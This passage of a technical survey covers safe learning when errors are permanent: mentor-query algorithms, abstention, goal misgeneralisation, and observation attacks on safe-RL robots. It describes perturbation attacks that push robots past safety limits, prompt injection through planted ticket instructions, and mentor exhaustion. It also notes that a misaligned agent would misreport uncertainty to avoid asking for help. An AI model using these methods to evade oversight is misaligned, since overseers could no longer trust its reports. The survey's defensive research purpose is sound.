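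*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore scores an agent by its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and the score is the product of these payoffs. The paper compares the agent with a mentor it can ask what to do. The goal is for the gap between their scores to shrink to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

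Although risk can only build up during a run, a longer run can have a smaller total risk because the agent is given the planned length, $T$, at the outset. An agent with a million steps planned can be more careful from the beginning than one with a thousand.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy argues that an agent needs prior knowledge to get around the impossibility result, and that people already have this knowledge for any task a person can do. The hard part is giving it to the agent, since much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor (Kosoy's term for a mentor) act in its place for any decision, and it then observes the advisor's action and the result.

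The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it goes through every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the advisor would never take it under one of them, the agent delegates.
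3. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If that was the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

The check works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. In the mirror-image example, one hypothesis is that b leads to the trap and the advisor always takes a, and the other is the reverse. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, it wants to take an action that the advisor would never take under the other, so it delegates. If b is the trap, the advisor takes a, and the agent discards the wrong hypothesis and never has to delegate again.

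Kosoy requires that, in every state, the advisor never take an action that destroys long-run value and that it take an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. The advisor can still be fairly poor, since with $\epsilon = 0.05$ almost 95% of its actions could be safe but useless. The agent can still do much better than the advisor, because it works out the best policy itself and uses the advisor mainly to learn which actions are safe.

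The bounds depend on a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a reward $n$ steps away count for $\gamma^n$ of its face value, so that the agent in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$\text{regret} = O\left((1-\gamma)^{1/4}\right), \qquad \text{delegations} = O\left((1-\gamma)^{-1/4}\right).$$

The bound on delegations is probabilistic. The agent may delegate more often than any given multiple of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, but this is unlikely if the multiple is large and the horizon is long. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the bound on delegations rises only tenfold.

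The factors hidden by the $O$ are large, though. The regret bound grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound doesn't drop below 1, the worst possible regret, until the horizon reaches at least 28 million steps. The algorithm may do far better than this worst-case bound. More fundamentally, the proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. I don't know how anyone would write a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one for a company's live system.

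### From similar situations to a general guarantee

With finitely many states, an agent that runs for long enough could ask about every one of them. A real database is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so an agent working on one has to apply the mentor's advice to situations it has never asked about. Plaut and his co-authors make this possible with an assumption they call local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be what the mentor would do there. Then for some number $L$ and any two situations $s$ and $s'$,

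$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

If the agent uses the mentor's answer from a similar situation, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

The distance between two situations depends on how they are described. Plaut and colleagues use the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two spots far apart. The file-tidying agent has a similar problem, because a description that leaves out backups will place a live folder close to its test copy. The theory requires the agent to measure exactly how far it is from situations it has asked about, but not to know the right description.

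Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even if local generalisation holds and the mentor is never wrong, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, the agent can't work out enough future answers from past ones. They therefore assume that the policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, in one of two senses. If the class has a finite "Littlestone dimension", an adversary who chooses every situation can force only a fixed number of wrong predictions about what the mentor would do. If it has only a finite "VC dimension", a weaker requirement, the adversary must be limited to choosing the probability distribution from which the next situation is drawn, and can't concentrate it too narrowly.

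Suppose the mentor deletes logs older than some exact age, which the agent doesn't know. An adversary who can pick ages with unlimited precision can always choose one in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie and force the agent to be wrong every time. The class of possible cutoff rules therefore has infinite Littlestone dimension. If the adversary can choose only a spread of ages, not an exact one, fewer of those ages fall in the uncertain range as it narrows, so the agent can learn the cutoff.

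The 2025 paper then proves its guarantee through three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

**Learning from occasional answers.** A standard algorithm predicts the mentor's action and is given the right answer every time. Here, the agent asks at random on about $k$ of its $T$ steps and trains the algorithm only on those steps. This multiplies the expected number of mistakes by at most about $T/k$. For example, if the algorithm would make at most five mistakes on the steps with answers, and the agent asks on one step in a hundred, it should make at most about 500 mistakes overall.

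**Limiting the harm from each mistake.** Any of those 500 mistakes could be fatal. So before following a prediction, the agent finds the nearest unfamiliar situation in which it has already asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that situation is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and remembers it. By local generalisation, each remaining mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, 500 mistakes add at most 0.5 percentage points. This requires more questions, on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ to cover a space of $n$ dimensions.

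**From avoiding catastrophe to doing the job.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. An agent can fall behind its mentor by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, or by acting worse in the states it is in. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, the guarantee from the previous reduction holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so the proof can use payoffs that track the chance of ending up in worse states. The agent's regret on the job is then at most $T+1$ times the bound on added catastrophe risk. Since that bound shrinks as $T$ grows, regret is sublinear.

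With suitable choices of $k$ and $\varepsilon$, regret and the number of queries both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving aside logarithms and other factors. The agent gradually comes to match its mentor and to ask less often, with no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment beyond the assumptions above. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had proved this before for an unbounded environment where errors can be permanent. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one promises only to do nearly as well as its mentor, so a reckless mentor would leave it without much protection.

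The exponent is a serious practical problem. The table shows how the query bound behaves if every omitted factor equals 1.

| Dimensions $n$ | Growth of regret and queries | Queries as a share of a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | $T^{201/202}$ | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

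The bound on added catastrophe risk shrinks at the same slow rate. In ten dimensions, the theorem would allow the agent to keep asking about half the time for a million steps. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for a similar setting in which every error is recoverable, so irreversibility doesn't cause the slow rate. It comes from having to cover a high-dimensional space with examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of data could remove much of this burden, but they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

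### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Mentors are expensive and sometimes unavailable. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has learned a policy in training and must decide, for each new input, whether to follow it or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it goes ahead. They measure unfamiliarity as distance from a point that represents the training data, where the policy is known to earn a positive reward. They also assume that reward changes with distance at a limited rate $L$, so it can't drop suddenly as inputs become less familiar.

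They prove that such an agent needs caution. If the inputs are spread so widely that their average distance is infinite, then for some rewards, any algorithm that always acts on its first input has infinite expected regret. But caution isn't enough when every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose every input is at distance $T$, and the policy is either good everywhere or gets worse as inputs get further from training. Testing the policy once could lose about $LT$ in reward, while never testing it could mean giving up a reward of 1 on all $T$ steps, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ either way.

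Their algorithm works between these extremes. It draws a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the training point and divides it into small cubes. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it follows its policy in each cube until it has enough evidence that doing so is harmful there, and then abstains in that cube for good. The bound on its expected regret has two parts. The cost of testing cubes grows at most in proportion to

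$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\;T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\;(\sigma^2+L),$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. The opportunities missed by abstaining cost at most $T$ times the share of inputs that fall outside the region. Both parts are sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the logarithms matter a great deal. In two dimensions, with the constants set to 1, the cost of testing alone exceeds the cost of always abstaining until $T$ reaches about $10^{20}$.

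The theorem also covers a weaker kind of permanence than a true trap. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their setting are irreparable only for a fixed run length, because a long enough run could make up for any finite loss. Their agent learns by making mistakes that are bad but tolerable. In a true trap no mistake is tolerable, and a single test inside the trusted region could delete the only copy of the invoices. The theorem also assumes that there is an action that is always safe. A file-tidying agent can usually leave a file where it is, but a car at speed on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

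### Which assumptions survive an attacker

Some of these guarantees hold even in hostile environments. The catastrophe model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell includes an adversary who can choose each situation after seeing everything that has happened so far. If the mentor's policy is simple enough, the agent's added risk still shrinks to zero. In the theorem about doing the whole job, the adversary has less freedom, because it must fix the rules of the environment, the starting conditions and the mentor's policy in advance. Liaw and Plaut assume that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so their result does not cover an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker could at least keep the agent idle by sending it only unfamiliar inputs.

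An attacker could also exhaust the mentor. In the asking-for-help theorems, the bound on queries grows with the $n$th power of the spread of situations the agent meets, so an adversary who keeps inventing stranger situations can keep the agent asking for help. The bound on added risk has no such term, so in theory the agent would ask too often before it became dangerous. I am less confident of this with a human mentor, because people who have to answer thousands of odd requests may start approving them without much thought.

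The proofs also assume that the agent observes its situation accurately. An attacker who alters its observations, as researchers have done with simulated robots, can make a new situation look familiar, and the agent will then act without asking. Prompt injection is a less clear case. An agent that reads a support ticket containing planted instructions sees the ticket accurately, and the ideal agent in the theorems would notice that the ticket was unusual and ask. But if the same language model both reads the ticket and judges how unusual it is, the planted text may also influence that judgement.

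The mentor must also be honest and well informed. If an attacker can impersonate the mentor, or hide the dangerous part of a request from the mentor, the agent will copy a harmful answer and reuse it in similar situations. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, permanently discards the true hypothesis if its advisor ever takes an action that the hypothesis rules out.

Finally, the theorems depend on the agent cooperating. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, and presents the approach as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to catch a misaligned one. So the theorems offer little protection against the hidden schemer in Yudkowsky's argument, which would recognise its opportunity and not ask for help.

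### Whether agents recognise unfamiliar situations

Even without an attacker, an agent has to notice that it is somewhere new before it can ask for help. The theorems about asking for help assume that it can do this perfectly. Experiments with video games suggest that current methods fall far short of that.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides the main test. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels it is somewhere else, and the agent often misses it and runs skilfully to the end of the level. Training did not distinguish between the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall. A companion game, Maze, creates similar ambiguities for a mouse searching for its goal. The agents pursue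 the wrong goal less often if some training levels have randomly placed coins, but the developers must first think of moving the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. They ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking. Five methods based on the agent's uncertainty about which action to take all beat never asking. But with these methods, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came upon the coin in an unexpected place.

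The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector trained to recognise normal observations. It did somewhat better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen rather than the raw picture. Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the uncertainty-based methods. The random rule produced at least some requests early in the level, when help was still useful.

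Much better timing was possible. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to call for help, using the test levels themselves, which a real deployment wouldn't allow. The first received the screen image, and called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the original agent's internal representation, and called for help more often when the coin was out of view (13.4%) than when it was visible (6.1%). It had learned to call for help near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. This suggests that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that relies on that state could have detected that the coin had moved.

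In a 2026 follow-up study of CoinRun and Maze by Czempin and colleagues, once the agent asked for help, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level. In Plaut's account of the CoinRun results, two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. More complex detectors, including Deep-SVDD and an ensemble method, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

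The fixed-probability rule is essentially the random baseline from the earlier study, and it works as a crude timer. If the agent has a 0.2% chance of asking at each step, it will ask in about 10% of levels that would otherwise last 50 steps and in about 63% of those that would last 500. Levels last much longer when the agent is stuck at the wall than when it gets the coin, so most requests come when something has gone wrong.

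This is a sensible rule in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. Plaut notes this limitation and suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. The timer would then be much less useful, since the agent would often die before it asked for help. The file-tidying agent is closer to that version, because a wrong deletion takes a single step and the time spent so far would not help predict it.

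The difficulty isn't confined to CoinRun, which could be an unusually hard case because a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtle change. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agents had mastered their training tasks without an expert and then faced unfamiliar ones with an expert available. Across more than 2,600 learned policies, no method was consistently best, and a substantial gap remained between the policies the methods found and the best possible one. The researchers attribute this mainly to the simple kinds of policy that the methods considered, so better methods may well close part of the gap.

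When errors are permanent, a fairly good detector of unfamiliar situations can still be inadequate. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 such situations during its working life, and acting alone in any of them carries a 10% chance of ruin. If its detector catches 99% of them, the agent will act alone in about ten, and its chance of avoiding ruin in all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For a 99% chance, the detector could miss only about one situation in 10,000.

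## Simulated robots that obey safety limits until their observations are attacked

An agent can fail in a familiar situation if someone falsifies its sensor readings. Liu, Guo and colleagues studied this with simulated robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022, revised 2023). The robots had learned to respect safety limits and kept to them well when nobody interfered, but small changes to their observations made some of them break the limits on almost every step.

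### Why the best permitted policy has no margin

The robots' training problem is a version of the safety constraint described earlier. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward under a policy $\pi$, $V_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost and $\kappa$ for the limit. The aim is

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa.$$

Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best permitted one. Every tempting policy must break the safety limit, because no permitted policy can earn more than the best permitted one. For example, a car that is rewarded for distance and has to obey a speed limit can always earn more by speeding.

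Whenever tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy uses up its whole cost allowance. Suppose the limit is 5 and somebody proposes a policy with an expected cost of 3 as the best one. Take any tempting policy, say with a cost of 25, and follow it in one episode out of eleven. The average cost is then

$$\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 25+\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 3 = 5,$$

which is still permitted, and the average reward is higher than before. So the proposed policy wasn't the best. The same trick works for any policy that leaves part of its allowance unused, so the optimum has a cost of exactly $\kappa$, and any attack that raises its cost at all breaks the limit.

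The argument holds only if the limit applies to average cost rather than to the cost of each episode, and if the policy can make a random choice at the start of an episode and remember it. Liu and colleagues think the second condition rarely matters, because in most environments an ordinary policy can also have an average cost exactly at the limit.

Trained robots aren't perfect optimisers, though. In the experiments the cost limit was 5, and the standard policy for one task, Car-Run, had an average cost of only 0.16, yet the attacks still worked. The likely reason is that the task adds 1 to the cost for each step above the speed limit, however small the excess. A car that drives just below the speed limit for a whole 200-step episode has a cost of 0, and driving slightly faster could raise that to 200. Reward pushes the car towards the speed limit, and a cost near zero doesn't show how close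 it has got.

### An attacker who wants the robot to do well

The attackers in the study can change each number in the robot's observation by at most $\varepsilon$. The robot's real position and speed stay the same, but it chooses its action from the false numbers.

One attacker looks for the false observation that leads to the action with the highest expected future cost, while the other looks for the highest expected future reward. The reward attacker can make the robot break its safety limit even though they share the same goal. The best permitted policy already earns as much reward as the limit allows, so an attacker who gets it to earn more has turned it into a tempting policy, which breaks the limit.

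Such an attack is also hard to notice. Operators usually set alarms for poor performance, such as late deliveries, so a vehicle that arrives early gets no attention. Safety violations may be harder to measure than performance, and some become obvious only when the vehicle hits something.

Earlier attacks on learned policies mostly tried to reduce reward, which is a poor test of safety. On Car-Run, an attacker that minimised reward cut it from 561 to 497 but left the cost at zero, because the car slowed down and stayed within the speed limit. Testers who tried only this attack would have concluded that the policy remained safe.

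### What the attacks did

Liu and colleagues used a simulated car, drone and walking "ant". In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and crossing them or speeding counts against its safety limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside its permitted zone. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each trained policy for 50 episodes under each attacker.

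The standard method, PPO-Lagrangian, puts a price on cost and adjusts the price during training according to how the robot's cost compares with the limit. These are the Car-Run results at $\varepsilon = 0.05$:

| Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost under the cost attacker | Cost under the reward attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 561 | 0.16 | 184 | 184 |
| With random noise | 557 | 0 | 184 | 184 |
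| Against the cost attacker | 506 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Against the reward attacker | 498 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Under attack, the standard car went from almost no violations to breaking the limit on about nine steps in ten. Its reward rose 11%, from 561 to 625, so it was probably driving only about a tenth faster. The cost of 184 therefore measures how persistently the car broke the limit, not how dangerously. A car that crashed once at high speed could have a much lower cost.

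Training on random noise did not protect the robots, even though the noise was as large as the attacks. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' earlier result on image classifiers. A robot can train on many noisy observations without encountering one like those an attacker would choose.

Training against the cost attacker, a form of adversarial training, removed nearly all the violations on Car-Run but reduced the reward by about 10%. The other tasks were harder. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the standard policy, then for the policy trained against the cost attacker. The perturbation limit was 0.05 for Car-Circle and 0.025 for the drone and ant.

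| Task | Reward, no attack | Cost under the cost attacker | Cost under the reward attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 79 → 3.0 | 79 → 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 66 → 2.2 | 121 → 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 39 → 1.4 | 89 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 24 → 0.9 | 20 → 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 67 → 1.9 | 81 → 9.0 |

Reward without an attack fell by 40% on Car-Circle and 56% on Drone-Circle. A company whose robots rarely face an attacker might well not accept that loss. The reward attacker also wasn't always stealthy. It raised the standard policy's reward in four of the six tasks, but on Drone-Circle it cut reward from 707 to 122, which any operator would notice.

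The last column shows that a low cost under the "maximum cost" attack is not a worst-case figure. In all five tasks, the policies in this table averaged less than 5 under the cost attacker and more than 5 under the reward attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy which stays within the limit under the cost attacker will stay within it under every attacker with the same $\varepsilon$, but the proof assumes a perfect cost attacker. The one in the experiments searches step by step, using a learned estimate of future cost, and evidently misses some of the worst observations. On Car-Circle it did less than half as much damage to the standard policy as the reward attacker did.

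Training under attack can also go wrong. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of an attack compound over a run, so an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while the agent learns little from one that is too weak. Liu and colleagues therefore started with small perturbations and enlarged them gradually. Training failed altogether with some of their comparison methods. Two versions of the ant in the Circle task had a cost of zero under every attack only because they had learned almost nothing, and their reward was below 1.

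### What slower driving buys

If robots are vulnerable because they operate too close to the safety limit, a robot that keeps a larger margin should be harder to attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence for this. It compares a standard Car-Run policy with policies from another safe-learning algorithm, FOCOPS, that happened to drive more slowly. The slower cars' reward was 721 to 794, which is 7% to 15% below the standard policy's 853. Under attack, the slower cars had no violations up to $\varepsilon = 0.10$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.20$ their safety cost was between 29 and 68, against 257 for the faster car.

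The algorithm probably didn't protect them, since cost rose from zero to 31 under the cost attacker and 49 under the reward attacker when Liu and colleagues attacked FOCOPS policies on Car-Circle. The slower speed is a more plausible explanation, although nobody tested this by varying speed alone. Testers could look for this kind of safety margin without attacking the robot, by recording how close it comes to each limit as well as how often it crosses one.

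Fan and colleagues also showed how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Liu and colleagues' attackers could look inside the policy and its estimates of reward and cost. Fan and colleagues gave their attacker only 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and a simulator of the same task to practise in. From these it learned a rough model of the robot, its surroundings and the safety limit. On Car-Run at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this attacker caused fewer than two violations in a 300-step episode, whereas Liu and colleagues' attackers had caused 184 in 200 steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$, it caused 257. Hiding the policy seems to have forced the attacker to make larger changes, but it didn't prevent the attack.

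The evidence on the best defence is inconsistent. One alternative to training under attack is to penalise a policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly. Liu and colleagues found that this worked badly. On Car-Circle, all three versions had costs above 80 under the reward attacker. Fan and colleagues tested policies that Liu's team had released, with perturbations of 0.10, and got nearly the opposite ranking. The best of the penalised policies had a cost of 0.8 on Car-Circle, while those trained against the cost and reward attackers had costs of about 65. But Fan's team tested one policy for each method instead of five, and the 0.8 rose to 7.5 when the attacker could see inside the policy.

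*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that link each false observation to the one before and allow the changes to grow over time. For a simulated ball in the Run task, a policy trained against the ordinary cost attacker had a cost of 4.6 under that attacker and 29 under the linked attack. For a car in the same task, the linked attack made almost no difference. The paper's defence kept the cost below 4 under linked attacks in all four tasks, but under the ordinary cost attacker it did worse than the older training in every task.

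### A theorem that guarantees nothing at ordinary settings

Experiments only show what happened under the attacks somebody tried. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that any attacker restricted to $\varepsilon$ can do over a whole episode. If a policy respects the limit $\kappa$ without an attack, its expected discounted cost under attack is at most

$$\kappa + 2L\varepsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

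Here $C$ is the largest possible cost of one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $p$ is the highest chance, from any state, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The number $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to its observations. Changing an observation by $\varepsilon$ shifts the probability of any group of actions by at most $L\varepsilon$.

Take $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The terms multiply to

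$$0.1\times(100+1{,}980)\times(p+99),$$

which is more than 20,000 whatever $p$ is. But a robot that pays the maximum cost on every step forever has a discounted total of only $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The theorem rules out nothing that could happen. With the discount factor the experiments actually used, 0.995, the largest possible total is 200 and the bound is above 160,000.

The guarantee becomes informative only when $L\varepsilon$ is tiny. The table keeps $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ and sets $p$ to 1.

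| $L\varepsilon$ | Most that the attack can add to the cost, by the theorem |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,800 |
| 0.01 | 992 |
| 0.0025 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 28 |
| 0.0002 | 4.3 |

The theorem gives a useful bound only if $L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0025, and $L\varepsilon$ must be about ten times smaller still to keep the added cost below 5. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, a value of 0.0025 means that $L$ is 0.05. Even if an observation changed by a whole unit, the policy could then shift the probability of any group of actions by no more than five percentage points. A policy that responds so little to its observations would be hard to attack, but it would also have trouble steering a car.

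The bound is loose because the proof allows for one changed action to lead to the maximum cost on every later step, and adds this up over the episode. Liu and colleagues describe it as tight because it shrinks to $\kappa$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but that shows only that it is right when there is no attack. The bound also barely falls when a policy keeps away from danger. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0 changes the last factor only from 100 to 99, although keeping a distance from the limit seems to have made a large difference to the slower cars.

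### Certificates for a particular policy

A general theorem has to cover every policy with a given $L$. Certification methods instead calculate how large an attack one trained policy can provably withstand. The result is a lower bound, so the policy may withstand larger attacks.

Most of these methods certify reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certified radii, and certifies a minimum expected return against an attacker with a total budget $\tau$ for the episode. If the attacker spreads that budget evenly over 200 steps, each step gets only $\tau/\sqrt{200}$, or about $0.07\tau$. A certificate for a total budget can therefore look much stronger than it is when compared with experiments that give the attacker a new budget $\varepsilon$ at every step.

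Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replaced average reward with a measure that also penalises variation between runs. They found that training a policy to be more risk-averse first raised its certified minimum, then lowered it as the policy became too cautious to earn much reward.

A certified minimum reward doesn't protect against the reward attacker, so a safety certificate has to cover the violations themselves. On Car-Run, the attacked car earned more than the unattacked one, so it would have passed any minimum-reward test that the unattacked car passed, even though it was speeding on nine steps in ten.

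Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, developed one for simulated driving. Their procedure starts from a known state and works as follows:

1. Choose a small $\varepsilon$. For each observation on the car's normal path, calculate every action that an attacker with that $\varepsilon$ could possibly cause.
2. Simulate where each of those actions would lead, calculate the possible actions there, and continue to a fixed number of steps.
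3. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, certify this $\varepsilon$ and try a larger one. If any branch does, stop and report the last value that passed.

The number of possible branches grows exponentially, but an attacker with a small $\varepsilon$ can cause only a small fraction of them. For 15 steps, the procedure had to examine fewer than one in 100,000 branches. Ordinary adversarial training gave policies with no meaningful certificate. The most consistent method combined training on certified bounds with extra training to recognise the positions of other cars under attack. It kept reward high and produced useful certificates in all three driving scenarios.

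These certificates are much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. However, they cover at most 15 steps, while the longest experiments by Liu and colleagues ran for 300 steps. The method also requires a simulator that correctly predicts the result of each action. If the real road is slipperier than the simulated one, the certificate no longer applies.

Certification can also guide a robot while it is running. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) tested a simulated robot that chose the action with the best guaranteed worst case, given that a pedestrian might be anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the observed position. This reduced collisions, but above an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1 the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think the wider margin included situations too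 unlike its training for its estimates to be reliable. They add that a robot with perfect estimates could still get stuck if every action might end in a collision.

### When the world changes and the observations are accurate

All these methods assume that the robot's surroundings respond to its actions as before. An adversary could break this assumption by pushing the robot, oiling the floor or driving another vehicle into its path. For example, in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) put a moving adversary in a six-by-six grid, where it tried to collide with an agent heading for a goal. The agent could see the adversary correctly when it was in a neighbouring cell, so the danger came from the adversary's actions.

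Robust Markov decision processes are the usual mathematical framework for changed surroundings. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed set of probabilities for what happens after each action. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes the robust version, which replaces them with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible probabilities and judges a policy by the worst member. With a safety constraint, the problem becomes

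$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_c(\pi,P)\le\kappa.$$

For a delivery robot, $\mathcal{P}$ might contain every floor from dry to wet and every load from empty to full. A policy that solves the problem stays within the limit on all of them.

The disturbance that most reduces reward may differ from the one that causes the worst safety violations. A headwind slows a car and lowers its reward, while a tailwind may push it over the speed limit. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that a common training method can fail because it uses a single adversary for a weighted mix of reward and safety violations. If that adversary produced only headwinds, training would not reveal the speeding.

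Researchers have made progress on these problems. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) improve the policy while an adversary worsens the transition probabilities, and prove that the method converges when learning from samples. The proven rate of $T^{-1/3}$ is slow, since reducing the error bound to a tenth requires making $T$ a thousand times as large.

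A robust policy's guarantees hold only within its uncertainty set, which people choose. If the designers of the file-tidying agent consider slow networks and full disks but forget that the live system has no snapshot, even a perfect solution to the robust problem won't protect the customer records.

### A real track, and attacks without a limit

Liu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, but Fan and colleagues tried their attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The attack altered numbers inside the robot's perception software after it had processed the camera image. The robot completed all 20 runs without leaving the track when there was no attack, and all five runs with random changes of the same size as the attack. Under attack it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after about 93 of the 300 steps. The difference is striking, but the experiment was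 small and tested only one robot with one policy. The researchers also didn't try to fool the camera itself, which could be harder.

An intruder with that kind of access might not stay within a limit of $\varepsilon$. The limit makes the mathematics possible, and it is realistic for sensor errors and for changes small enough to escape notice. But it doesn't describe an attacker who can replace the whole observation, since no policy that relies only on that observation could then tell a clear road from a blocked one. There is also no obvious $\varepsilon$ for a support ticket, because a stranger can write anything in it.

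Permanent harm is mostly missing too. The simulated car gets one penalty point for each step it spends speeding, and the count resets to zero in the next episode. Leaving the track ended the real robot's run, but the robot could start again.

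## Whether training against known attacks protects against new ones

Liu and colleagues' robots mostly kept to their safety limits under the attack they had trained against, but several broke them under a different attack of the same size. For systems that read text or play games, adversarial training usually runs as a loop:

1. Attackers look for inputs that make the current system fail.
2. Developers add those failures to the training data, along with ordinary examples so that the system stays good at its job.
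3. They retrain the system.
4. Attackers start again on the retrained version.

Suppose the file-tidying agent obeys instructions planted in support tickets, and engineers retrain it on a few thousand such tickets until it ignores all the planted instructions. It may have learned never to treat text in a ticket as an order, which would also protect it from new instructions, or it may have learned only to recognise those particular tickets. It would pass a test on the old tickets in either case, so someone has to try new attacks on the retrained agent to find out which it learned.

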